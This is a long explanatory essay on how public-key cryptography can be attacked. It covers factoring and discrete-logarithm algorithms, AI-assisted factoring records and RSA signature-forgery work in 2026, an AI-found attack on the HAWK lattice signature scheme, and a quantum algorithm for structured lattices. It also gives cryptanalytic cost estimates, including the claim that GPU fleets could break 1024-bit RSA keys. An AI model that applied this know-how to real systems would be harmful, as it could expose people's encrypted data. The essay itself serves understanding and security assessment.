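For a 1024-bit number, ln n is about 709.8 and ln ln n is about 6.565. The cube root of ln n is 8.92, and ln ln n raised to the power 2/3 is 3.506. Multiplying these by 1.923 gives 60.1, and e^60.1 is about 2^87 steps. For 2048 bits, the product is 1.923 × 11.24 × 3.749, or 81.0, which corresponds to about 2^117 steps. Doubling the key length from 1024 to 2048 bits therefore multiplies the number of steps by about a billion.

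| Method | 1024 bits | 2048 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Trial division | 2^512 | 2^1024 |
| Quadratic sieve | 2^98 | 2^146 |
| Number field sieve | 2^87 | 2^117 |

The estimate leaves out the correction term, which matters at practical sizes, and a "step" isn't a fixed amount of computing. It also leaves out memory, although the final system of equations has to fit on closely connected machines.

The raw figure can be far off. In 2020, researchers factored RSA-250, an 829-bit challenge number, in about 2,700 core-years on 2.1-gigahertz processors (Schneier, 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*). A core-year is one processor core running for a year, so the computation took about 2^67 clock cycles, whereas the formula gives 2^79 steps. If the formula were off by the same factor at 2048 bits, the attack would take about 2^105 cycles, close to the 107 bits of security that Cook gives for such a key in *New RSA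 number factored*. The formula is more useful for comparing two key sizes. Scaling up the RSA-250 result this way gives around 600 trillion core-years for a 2048-bit key on the 2020 hardware.

The original analysis also relied on plausible but unproven assumptions about how often the candidates factor into small primes. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reported that Google Research published an AI-generated proof of the running time without such assumptions in November 2026. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware wallet maker Ledger, pointed out that the proof doesn't make factoring faster. Recommended key lengths were already based on the estimated running time.

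Small improvements to the number field sieve would hardly matter to users. A variant that Don Coppersmith published in 1993 lowers the constant from 1.923 to 1.902, which by the formula reduces the work at 2048 bits by a factor of about 2.4. A change in the exponents would be far more serious. If someone found a method with the same constant but exponents of 1/4 and 3/4 instead of 1/3 and 2/3, a 2048-bit key would take only 2^75 steps to break, fewer than the formula gives for numbers people have already factored. Users could still recover by switching to very long keys, since a 15,360-bit key would take about 2^150 steps.

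Longer keys would not help against a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the key length. If the running time grew as the cube, doubling the key length would multiply the attacker's work by eight, but it would slow down the key's owner by about as much. Shor's algorithm runs in polynomial time on a quantum computer, but no one has published a classical equivalent.

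### Two kinds of discrete logarithm

Attackers can use a version of the number field sieve against Diffie-Hellman key exchange modulo a large prime. The leading formula for the number of steps is the same as for factoring, so 1024-bit and 2048-bit primes again give about 2^87 and 2^117 steps. In 2019 one team factored a 795-bit number and computed a discrete logarithm modulo a prime of the same size (Schneier, 2019, *RSA-240 Factored*).

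The method works because remainders are whole numbers, which can factor into small primes. In the toy exchange with powers of 5 modulo 23, Alice published 8, which is 2 × 2 × 2. Since 5² leaves remainder 2, each factor of 2 adds 2 to the exponent, so Alice's secret is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. At realistic sizes, an attacker first works out the exponents of many small primes and then factors the target the same way.

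Points on an elliptic curve have no useful equivalent of small primes. On a well-chosen curve, the attacker has to use methods that work in any group. One of these methods would find Bob's secret exponent from the 19 he published. Working modulo 23, the attacker lists the powers of 5 from 5^0 to 5^4, which are 1, 5, 2, 10 and 4. The attacker then divides 19 by 5^5 repeatedly, getting 9, 20 and 1, and stops because 1 is on the list as 5^0. It took three divisions by 5^5 to reach 5^0, so the exponent is 3 × 5 + 0 = 15. The attacker computed eight numbers instead of trying up to 22 exponents.

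The number of steps this shortcut takes is about the square root of the number of possible exponents, or 2^128 on a 256-bit curve. The method in the example would also need an impossible amount of memory, but Pollard found a way to get the same result with very little.

Some elliptic curves have special properties that an attacker can use, so a curve has to be chosen carefully. In the 1990s, mathematicians found that if the number of points on a curve equals the prime modulus, a short calculation recovers the secret. They also found a way to move the problem from certain other curves into a finite field, where faster methods apply. Standards exclude both kinds. These discoveries came from mathematical insight and needed no quantum computer, but neither has weakened the standard curves.

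### The assumption that failed in 2013

In 2013, Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry, Antoine Joux and Emmanuel Thomé found a much faster classical algorithm for one class of discrete logarithms. The algorithm disproved an assumption that some cryptographic schemes had depended on.

Their algorithm works in finite fields of small characteristic. A field has characteristic 2 if adding any element to itself gives zero, and characteristic 3 if adding three copies of it gives zero. The elements of a large field like this are polynomials with coefficients from a small set, such as 0 and 1. Like whole numbers, polynomials can be split into smaller factors, so sieve-like methods worked on them too.

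These fields also have a property that ordinary numbers lack. In characteristic 2, (a + b)² equals a² + b², because the middle term 2ab vanishes. As a consequence, if a small field has q elements, the polynomial x^q − x splits into q linear factors. In the number field sieve, the attacker has to search for candidates that split, whereas here an identity supplies them. The 2013 algorithm uses this identity to express the logarithm of a complicated polynomial in terms of polynomials about half as complicated, then repeats the process until only simple ones remain.

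The running time is quasi-polynomial, growing roughly like b^(log b) for a field whose elements are b bits long. For large enough b, the algorithm is slower than any polynomial-time algorithm but much faster than the number field sieve.

The practical effects took a little longer to appear. Some schemes had used curves linked to fields of characteristic 2 or 3. An early analysis found that the new methods didn't weaken one such curve, rated at 128 bits. In 2014 Robert Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel improved the methods and put that curve's security at about 59 bits. They also broke a second curve with the same rating outright. By 2019 researchers had computed a discrete logarithm in a field with 30,750-bit elements, while the record for fields based on a large prime was 795 bits.

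The 2013 algorithm did not affect RSA because whole numbers have no equivalent of the rule (a + b)² = a² + b². Mathematicians have known since the 1960s how to factor polynomials over small fields efficiently, but that never led to a fast way of factoring integers. In Diffie-Hellman modulo a large prime p, the characteristic is p, so the matching identity has p factors, too many to write down. The standard elliptic curves mostly use large prime fields too, and no known map takes their discrete logarithms into a field where the 2013 algorithm would work efficiently.

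The episode does weaken one common argument for RSA, that the number field sieve has had no fundamental improvement since about 1990. The previous leading method for fields of characteristic 2, which Coppersmith found in 1984, had a running time of the same general form as the number field sieve's. That form remained the best known for those fields for 29 years, and then faster algorithms replaced it within months.

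### The factoring records of September 2026

The 829-bit record for factoring a hard RSA challenge number stood from February 2020 until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260. Lu works at Cognition, which makes the AI coding agent Devin. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with help from Claude.

Scientific American at first reported that Lu seemingly hadn't used AI, but noted conflicting accounts from Devin itself. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) later credited Devin with helping to set the first record and Claude the second. Both agents adapted existing open-source factoring software to run on otherwise idle GPUs. The Weis computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*), equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running the whole time.

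Neither record used a new factoring algorithm. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks the subject, describes the 2026 records as "faster engineering, not a math break". Thomé, one of the four discoverers of the 2013 algorithm, estimated that RSA-260 took about three times as much work as RSA-250, close to the formula's figure of 2.6. For RSA-896, the formula gives about seven times the work of RSA-250, or 18,000 core-years on the 2020 processors. Weis needed 30 GPU-years, so each GPU did the work of roughly 600 of those cores.

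Faster engineering is enough to threaten older keys. Weis said that many organisations with data-centre GPU fleets could now break 1024-bit keys, and a rough calculation supports this. By the formula, factoring a 1024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, or about 900 GPU-years. That is about a month on 10,000 GPUs. A 2048-bit number would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, or about a trillion GPU-years.

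### DeepMind's work on 1024-bit RSA

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published two papers on 1024-bit RSA. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the agents had found two ways to reduce the cost of attacks, but that keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure.

Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, discussed the signature forgery that another group demonstrated in September and named privacy services run by Apple and Cloudflare as possible targets. The attacker needs a signing service that accepts chosen inputs and must submit about four billion of them before choosing what to forge.

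Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reported that two DeepMind agents repeated the attack on the same key with 391 core-years of computing instead of 1,380. The calculation took 3.2 days on up to 300,000 cores and 16 GPUs. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 distributed experiments and fixed their own bugs. Cryptographers from the University of California, San Diego, and the French institute Inria also took part. Most of the gain came from better code and organisation rather than a new idea. The test was easier than the original in one respect, because it used a test problem known in advance and software that imitated a signing device, whereas the September group had attacked a real hardware module.

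DeepMind and its partners estimated that factoring the same key would take 500,000 to a million core-years. Their estimate is in line with the public record, since scaling up from RSA-250 with the formula gives about 540,000. Forging a signature this way therefore takes less than a thousandth of the computation needed to factor the key, though it gives the attacker much less.

The attack does apply to some padded signatures. One older padding format gives no extra protection if the attacker controls at least 65 of the block's 128 bytes. The attack doesn't apply when the signing device computes the document's hash itself. For 32-byte hashes such as SHA-256, the researchers estimated that their new method improves on the earlier algorithm by a factor of about 1,600, but they haven't run it at realistic sizes. This is a larger algorithmic gain than any in the factoring records, though its practical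 value is still unknown.

The second paper is about factoring many 1024-bit keys. An attacker would do one large preparatory calculation, which would take about as much computation as breaking a single key. Each further key would take about one-thirtieth of the usual computation. Nobody has implemented the method, and the thirtyfold saving comes from a mathematical model. It would matter most to someone with a large collection of old keys. NIST no longer allows new signatures with 1024-bit keys but still permits systems to verify old ones.

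### Has factoring run out of neglected ideas?

The public results from 2026 show that known attacks on RSA take fewer resources with AI. It is harder to judge whether AI could find a fundamentally better algorithm. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, gave a reason for doubt in a comment that Schneier quoted with approval on 30 November.

Marlinspike accepts that language models know more fields than any one person and can find new results by connecting them. He suspects this explains part of their recent success in mathematics, though he admits he is "very much not a mathematician". But he thinks factoring is different because the problem is easy to state, very widely understood, and has been studied for centuries. Its use in cryptography has also given people a strong incentive to find shortcuts. If an advance in some distant field had helped with factoring, someone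 would probably have noticed.

Others expect AI to succeed. In *Is public-key encryption in danger of collapse?*, Bryan (2026), writing as a philosopher rather than a number theorist, argues that language models are well suited to breaking public-key schemes and that some schemes may already be broken. In March, the programmer known as geohot went further in *Polynomial Time Factoring Algorithm* (2026), betting that AI was a few models away from factoring in polynomial time with 500 lines of Python. He doesn't believe that quantum physics gives a different order of computing power, so he expects a classical algorithm to factor as quickly as a quantum computer could. Fast factoring would follow if ordinary computers could efficiently simulate quantum ones, but most experts doubt that they can, and geohot offers no method.

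Marlinspike's argument is stronger than these predictions because it explains why factoring might differ from other problems. It makes an easy, overlooked link less likely. But almost any mathematician can recognise a factoring problem, and many may not know the theory that might solve it. The number field sieve, which Pollard proposed 11 years after RSA appeared, uses fairly advanced algebraic number theory. The 2013 algorithm came from specialists who already knew the discrete logarithm problem well and found a better way to use an identity that every algebraist knows, without needing an outsider's theorem. AI could make progress in the same way, by working on a familiar problem for longer than people have.

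AI systems have also begun to settle problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, so a problem's long history of failed attempts is now weaker evidence that it will stay unsolved. But a problem can be open either because nobody has found the right proof or because what people are looking for doesn't exist, and a polynomial-time classical factoring algorithm may not exist.

Even if Marlinspike is right about factoring, his argument is less reassuring about elliptic curves. Cryptographers have used them only since 1985, and few people outside the field know the specialised mathematics needed to understand the attacks. The theory of these curves is large and still growing, and it contains many results that nobody has examined for use in cryptanalysis. Kani's 1997 theorem was one of them until 2022, when researchers used it to break SIDH.

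## Are lattice schemes exposed to new mathematics?

Cook accepts that lattice-based cryptography is "believed to be immune to attacks from quantum computers" but sees no reason why it should be immune to new mathematics. Some evidence already supported him. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its AI models had found a weakness, exploitable without a quantum computer, in a lattice-based signature scheme. On 30 November, two days after the essay, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems that experts had believed to be immune to quantum attacks. Neither discovery threatens internet traffic today. Their long-term importance depends on the kind and size of lattice a scheme uses.

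### Learning with errors

An attacker on most lattice schemes must recover a secret key from equations with small errors, a problem called learning with errors (LWE). *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem* (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025) defines LWE as finding a list of secret numbers. The attacker receives many rows of coefficients and, for each row, the sum of the secret numbers multiplied by their coefficients, plus a small error. All arithmetic is modulo some number q.

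This table adds two rows to the earlier example, which has the secrets 3 and 5 and the modulus 17. The owner publishes the first and last columns and keeps the rest private.

| Coefficients | Exact answer | Error | Published answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 7 | 7 | +1 | 8 |
| 5, 3 | 13 | −1 | 12 |
| 11, 4 | 2 | +1 | 3 |

An attacker who ignores the errors and solves the first two equations by elimination gets 5 and 7. In the third equation, that pair gives 15, but the published answer is 3. The true pair is never off by more than 1. With a few more equations, no other pair would come that close in every equation, so an attacker could find the secrets by testing all 289 pairs. The smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 secret numbers, which makes such a search hopeless.

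The errors don't stop the owner from reading messages. To send one bit, Bob adds up some of the rows, say the first and third, and gets the coefficients 13 and 11 and the answer 11. If the bit is 1, he also adds 8, about half the modulus, to the answer. That makes 19, or 2 modulo 17, so he sends 13, 11 and 2. The owner computes 13 × 3 + 11 × 5 = 94, or 9 modulo 17, and subtracts it from 2 to get −7, or 10 modulo 17. This is much closer to 8 than to 0 or 17, so the bit is 1. If Bob had sent a 0, the owner would have got 2. The errors have to be large enough to defeat elimination, but if they add up to more than about a quarter of the modulus, the owner can't tell a 0 from a 1.

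Oded Regev introduced LWE in 2005. He proved that any efficient way to solve random LWE problems, even one that exploited some quirk of them, would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding fairly short vectors in every lattice, including the hardest ones. This theorem explains much of LWE's appeal, but it is asymptotic, so designers can't use it to choose a key length. They instead estimate how much computation the best known attacks would need.

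### What structure adds

Plain LWE takes up a lot of space because every equation needs its own row of random coefficients. Structured schemes generate many rows from one. In a small example with four secrets, the first row might be 2, 7, 1, 4. Each later row shifts the previous one a place to the right and moves the last number to the front with its sign changed. The second row is −4, 2, 7, 1, the third is −1, −4, 2, 7, and the fourth is −7, −1, −4, 2, so the first four numbers determine all sixteen. When the row length is a power of two, as here, mathematicians call the underlying number system a power-of-two cyclotomic ring, and the length is its degree.

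ML-KEM and ML-DSA combine several blocks of this kind, each of degree 256, so 256 numbers replace 65,536 in each block. These lattices are called module lattices. Their rank is the number of components, and the ML-KEM secret has one block of 256 numbers per component. The rank is 2 in ML-KEM-512, 3 in ML-KEM-768 and 4 in ML-KEM-1024. The matching version of LWE is Module-LWE, which *Module Learning With Errors and Structured Extrapolated Dihedral Cosets* (Wen and Zheng, 2026) describes as the fundamental hardness assumption under both standards.

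Designers accept the structure because it saves space and time. An ML-KEM-512 public key takes 800 bytes. The smallest version of FrodoKEM, a key-exchange scheme that uses unstructured LWE, needs 9,616 bytes, twelve times as much. An internet packet usually carries at most about 1,500 bytes, so the ML-KEM key fits into one packet while the FrodoKEM key needs seven. Structured blocks also allow a shortcut related to the fast Fourier transform, which cuts the 65,536 multiplications for each block to a few thousand.

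The regularity might also help an attacker. Applying the same shift to a short lattice vector gives another vector of equal length, so anyone who finds one short vector in a lattice of degree 256 has 256 of them. Yet Ryan (2026) reports in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, published by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, that the most practical attacks ignore the structure and treat a structured lattice as if it were as hard as a generic one. Structure had therefore seemed to weaken security hardly at all. Regev's theorem has a counterpart for structured schemes, but it covers only lattices with the same structure, so it doesn't help if those lattices are easier to attack than others.

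Cook treats lattice-based cryptography as a single group, but he could have divided it by his own criterion. Some lattice schemes use a table of independent random numbers, which contains more muddle than the tables other schemes make by shifting one row.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme that NIST was considering as an addition to its post-quantum standards. Its main selling point was efficiency. The security news site The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine candidates that reached the third round in May 2026.

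HAWK relies on the lattice isomorphism problem rather than LWE. The attacker sees two descriptions of the same lattice and has to find the transformation that connects them. In a two-dimensional version, the owner might choose the steps (2, 1) and (1, 1), which together reach every point of a square grid. The owner publishes their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and the number 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, which fixes the angle between them. The attacker knows that the lattice is a square grid but has to recover the steps. That is easy here because the only way to write 5 as a sum of two whole-number squares is 4 + 1, and the only way to write 2 is 1 + 1. It becomes very hard in the thousand or so dimensions that HAWK uses.

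A symmetry of a lattice, or automorphism, moves every point onto another lattice point without changing any distances, as a quarter turn does to a square grid. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a suitable symmetry of HAWK's lattice could use it to attack the scheme, but they didn't know whether one could be found efficiently. Anthropic announced on 28 July that Claude Mythos Preview had found one.

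The new attack still takes exponential time, but it cuts the effective key length roughly in half. HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its old security, which would remove much of its advantage over other schemes. The number of basic operations needed to recover a key, counted by the method in HAWK's specification, falls from 2^150 to at most 2^108 for HAWK-512, and from 2^288 to at most 2^182 for HAWK-1024. A rougher method from the same specification gives about 2^81 and 2^147. Anthropic considers the attack impractical at these sizes.

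HAWK's designers had also published a smaller version, HAWK-256, for cryptanalysts to attack and not for use. Recovering one of its keys was expected to take 2^64 operations, and the new attack does it in 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, describes this as the difference between an impractical attack and one that takes a few hours on a single server. The attack runs to completion on HAWK-256, so anyone can check that it recovers the key, which was not possible with Anthropic's attack on shortened AES.

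The project took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, starting with an extensive literature review. One copy considered the key idea but rejected it too early. Another found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that the attack was effective. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly gave advice on matters such as keeping track of ideas and choosing software. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, a month before publication. Birch reports that the designers confirmed the finding and withdrew HAWK from NIST's process.

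The HAWK attack is the best public evidence for Cook's view that lattice schemes are vulnerable to new mathematics, though he doesn't mention it in his essay, published four months later. The attack runs on ordinary computers and depends on structure that experts had failed to exploit in two years of review. But Anthropic says the attack is specific to HAWK and affects neither NIST's other signature candidates nor lattice cryptography in general. It also required less new theory than Cook's phrase "new mathematical discoveries" suggests, because the model mostly combined published methods more thoroughly than anyone else had.

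### The papers of 30 November

Anthropic's four papers of 30 November deal with problems much closer to the standards. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), the company used unreleased Claude models for the research. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on module lattices, including some versions of Module-LWE, in quasi-polynomial time. The 2013 algorithm for discrete logarithms in fields of small characteristic also takes quasi-polynomial time, but it runs on ordinary computers.

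People had been looking for a quantum attack on lattices for more than 20 years. In 2002 Regev showed how to turn lattice problems into a quantum problem called the dihedral coset problem, which Greg Kuperberg's quantum algorithm solves much faster than brute force. But Bai and colleagues point out that the conversion produces such enormous numbers that the combined method is no better than ordinary algorithms.

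In the summer of 2026, a cryptographer at Amazon Web Services claimed to have removed this obstacle in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026). Combined with Regev's conversion, the method would have solved LWE itself in polynomial time on a quantum computer, breaking unstructured schemes as well as structured ones. The blogger fprox discussed the possible consequences in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* and later added "update: No!" to the title.

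Anthropic's algorithm is narrower because it needs the extra structure. The company reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme. The other three papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices.

Anthropic had shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on 16 November, and CIRG published its own analysis on the same day as the papers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) treats the findings on unstructured lattices as "meaningful evidence" that mainstream schemes of that type can resist quantum computers. How much a failed search shows depends on the effort behind it, so CIRG asks AI labs to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much work they put into each.

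The first part of Cook's account to need revising was the expert belief that lattices resist quantum computers. Support for that belief is now weaker for structured lattices and somewhat stronger for unstructured ones. Anthropic's papers do not change the classical security of either, but other researchers have used OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems, to derive slightly faster classical attacks on structured lattices.

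### An asymptotic gain that loses at real sizes

For a module lattice of degree n and rank k, CIRG gives the running time of the new quantum algorithm as

n^(poly(k) × log n),

where poly(k) is some fixed polynomial in k. The formula leaves out less important factors. If the rank stays the same and only the degree grows, the running time is n^O(log n). The O stands for an unspecified constant factor, and in an exponent such a constant can be decisive.

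To see why, suppose an old attack takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 2^(20(log₂ n)²), or n^(20 log₂ n). Both formulas are invented for illustration and are not estimates of Anthropic's attack.

| n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^1280 |
| 1,024 | 2^1024 | 2^2000 |
| 4,096 | 2^4096 | 2^2880 |
| 16,384 | 2^16384 | 2^3920 |

At n = 256, log₂ n is 8, so the new attack's exponent is 20 × 64 = 1280. That makes it slower than the old one by a factor of 2^1024, so it doesn't weaken a scheme of this size. At n = 4096, log₂ n is 12 and the exponent is 20 × 144 = 2880, which makes the new attack faster by a factor of 2^1216. The two attacks take equal time at an n of about 2,570.

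Users lose a way of recovering from later attacks, because increasing n now adds much less security. Raising n from 256 to 16,384 would have multiplied the old attack's exponent by 64, but it only triples the new attack's exponent. The constant 20 in that exponent might also come down. At n = 256, a constant of 4 would make the two attacks equally fast, and a constant of 2 would bring the new attack down to 2^128 steps.

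### Why a degree of 256 matters

CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the real standards. 2^1000 has 302 digits, compared with 39 for 2^128. The group first used AI models to help optimise the attack, and its estimate makes assumptions that favour the attacker. The best earlier attacks are already far out of practical reach, and the new one needs vastly more computation. Each of its operations would also take far more resources, because it would have to run on a large quantum computer.

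CIRG calls the scale of the attack "galactic", a computer science term for algorithms that are faster only on inputs too large to arise in practice. Similarly, *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes the running time as longer than the life of the galaxy.

The standards' design also limits the attack's advantage. That advantage over earlier methods appears as the degree n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 in every version and add security by raising the rank k, which is part of the exponent in CIRG's formula. If poly(k) were k², again an invented example, the formula would give 2^256 steps at rank 2 and 2^1024 at rank 4.

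Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, revised his account when he learned about the dependence on rank. Before the papers came out on 30 November, he wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that the structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". In a later update, which Tsai quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), he called the dependence on rank the most important new piece of information. The effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that dependence.

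Ryan lists other obstacles. The sizes of the modulus and the errors strongly affect whether an attack succeeds, and Anthropic's own paper describes the attack as impractical for ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NIST is standardising a third scheme, the signature scheme FN-DSA. Its degrees, 512 and 1,024, are also much smaller than those at which the attack would be worthwhile.

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, often uses structured lattices with larger degrees, in the thousands or tens of thousands. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack in the near future, but leaves open whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the NIST standards or other practical systems that use structured lattices.

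### Lower confidence, but no emergency

Anthropic said its algorithm had lowered the company's "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to a Reuters report that Tsai also quotes. The company added that the finding poses no practical threat to current systems, and independent cryptographers agreed. Both statements can be true because users often need encrypted data to stay secret for decades, so long-term confidence depends on what attackers will be able to do by then.

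Aaronson drew the strongest conclusion about design. He expects post-quantum cryptography to fall back on generic lattice problems, with larger keys. He recalls asking people, when NIST chose structured schemes, why they wouldn't accept larger keys for a problem less likely to have a clever solution, and never getting an answer that fully made sense to him. The twelvefold size increase from ML-KEM to FrodoKEM is at least part of an answer, because it matters to a web company that handles billions of connections, though much less to someone who encrypts an archive once.

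CIRG recommends continuing to replace RSA and elliptic curves with the current post-quantum standards. Waiting would prolong the use of older systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. The group also advises users to choose the highest security level their application can support. In ML-KEM that means a higher rank, which by CIRG's formula also increases the resources the new attack needs.

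CIRG's other recommendations are precautions against attacks that nobody has found yet. It encourages hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, as OpenSSH does with elliptic curves and ML-KEM. It wants engineers to design systems so that they can replace a scheme quickly. It also urges NIST to standardise more kinds of post-quantum public-key schemes, even less efficient ones, because a large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve half of OpenSSH's hybrid and leave its security dependent on ML-KEM alone.

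Trail of Bits has simpler advice for people who already use the lattice standards. "Right now, do nothing," writes Ryan, who thinks a mistake in a hurried change is more likely to expose their data than the new attack is. In the longer term, he advises them to prepare to change key sizes or algorithms if standards bodies tell them to. NIST had not commented when Ryan wrote on 1 December, and he expected the assessment to take weeks or months. His advice is compatible with CIRG's, which is mainly for people still choosing a scheme.

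Eli Ben-Sasson (2026), a cryptographer who helped invent a hash-based proof system called STARKs, argues in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* for relying less on lattices. He writes that the points of a lattice form patterns, which AI is exceptionally good at spotting, and that hash-based cryptography is less patterned and so more resistant. He wants alternatives ready in case one approach fails, though he doesn't want to abandon lattices overnight. He has a commercial interest, since he co-founded and is chief executive of StarkWare, whose technology uses STARKs.

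His argument is close to Cook's distinction between mathematics and muddle. It has the same weakness, since patient analysts broke MD5 and SHA-1 even though both had little algebraic structure. Hash-based schemes also have fewer uses than lattice schemes. SLH-DSA can replace ML-DSA for signatures, but hash functions provide no practical replacement for ML-KEM. For key exchange, the alternatives to structured lattices are unstructured lattices and schemes based on error-correcting codes, such as McEliece.

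Others see the new attacks as part of how cryptographers normally come to trust a scheme. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. Her argument is close to Matthew Green's view that a migration is an ideal time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis. Goldwasser is a professor of mathematics at MIT and, like Ben-Sasson, has a company in the field, Duality Technologies.

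HAWK fits Green's argument well, because the attack came before anyone had deployed the scheme. ML-KEM fits it less well, because most web servers and browsers already support it, including Chrome and Safari, as do Signal and iMessage. Engineers deployed it early because an eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it later. That risk doesn't apply to signatures, since a forger who gets a quantum computer in 2040 can't use it to deceive someone in 2026. Protocols have therefore been slower to adopt ML-DSA, though some systems already sign software and certificates with it. Many designers can still choose larger parameters or a hash-based scheme before their systems depend on ML-DSA.

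## Does settling a famous conjecture help anyone break encryption?

Cook gives one reason to doubt that a lab is hiding a break of public-key cryptography, and it depends on the kind of mathematics AI has been producing. His argument has four premises:

- AI's recent successes have settled conjectures.
- A proof of something most mathematicians already believed gives an attacker nothing.
- An attack requires a new idea.
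- Finding such an idea takes more creativity than settling a conjecture.

If all four are true, a lab's published proofs are no sign that it can break RSA. But mathematicians can also settle a conjecture by disproving it. Computer scientists conjecture that many problems have no fast algorithm, and the usual way to disprove such a conjecture is to find a fast algorithm. One such conjecture is that ordinary computers can't factor large numbers quickly, and anyone who disproved it with a practical method would have broken RSA.

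### The Riemann hypothesis and the search for primes

Cook's own example, the Riemann hypothesis, supports him. It dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly primes occur among the whole numbers. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard formula for estimating this count is off by only 38,263. The hypothesis implies that the error at this size can't exceed about 1.1 million, and that this limit grows only a little faster than the square root of the number. A generalised version implies similar limits for particular kinds of primes, such as those ending in 7.

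On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised version. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that computer checks of all 175,187 files found no errors.

An attacker can't work out which two primes divide an RSA modulus just by knowing how many primes there are. The generalised Riemann hypothesis does have a direct link to cryptography, in how keys are made. To make a 2048-bit RSA key, a program picks random 1024-bit numbers and tests them until it finds two primes. It can't test them by looking for factors, because that would take far too long.

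Gary Miller published a faster test in 1976. To test whether n is prime, the program halves n − 1 until the result is odd. It raises a chosen base to that odd power and then squares the result repeatedly, keeping only remainders after division by n. If n is prime, only the remainders 1 and n − 1 have squares that leave remainder 1. For n = 561, the odd power is 35, and base 2 gives 263, 166, 67 and 1. The square of 67 leaves remainder 1, but 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 can't be prime.

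In this example, the test also helps factor 561, because 561 and 67 − 1 share the factor 33. But with an RSA modulus, the sequence almost never reaches 1, so the test shows only that the modulus isn't prime, which the attacker already knows.

Some composite numbers pass the test with certain bases. For example, 2047, which is 23 × 89, passes with base 2 but fails with base 3. Eric Bach proved that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, every composite number n fails with at least one base up to 2(ln n)². For a 1024-bit number, ln n is about 710, so the limit is about a million. If the hypothesis is true, a number that passes with every base up to that limit must be prime.

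Real programs try a few random bases instead. A composite number passes with a random base at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that it passes with 40 random bases is at most 1 in 2^80. That was good enough before the proof, so programs still don't need to run 25,000 times as many tests. Since 2002, mathematicians have also had a polynomial-time test that is always right and doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

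The proof does just as little for attackers, who could always have run a factoring method that relied on the hypothesis and checked the answer by multiplying. Daniel Shanks's method takes about n^(1/4) steps to factor n without the hypothesis and n^(1/5) with it. For a 2048-bit number, n^(1/5) is about 2^410, far more than the 2^117 steps given by the formula for the number field sieve.

The methods used in a proof may be more useful to an attacker than its conclusion. Castryck and Decru broke SIDH with a theorem that Kani had proved for unrelated reasons, and the Riemann proof may also contain tools that work elsewhere. Finding out will take time, because the original proof has about 17 million lines of code and a shorter version still has 76,000. Rubinstein's explanatory draft is 265 pages long and leaves the central inequality unproved. If the proof's tools ever help with factoring, they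 will be the kind of new idea that Cook says an attack needs.

### A refutation a month before the essay

Cook's account of AI's successes is harder to defend, because one of the biggest was refuting a conjecture. In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each showed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false.

The hypothesis concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, each with up to three variables, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. With n variables, trying every choice takes up to 2^n steps. Before October, the best proven methods took about 1.31^n.

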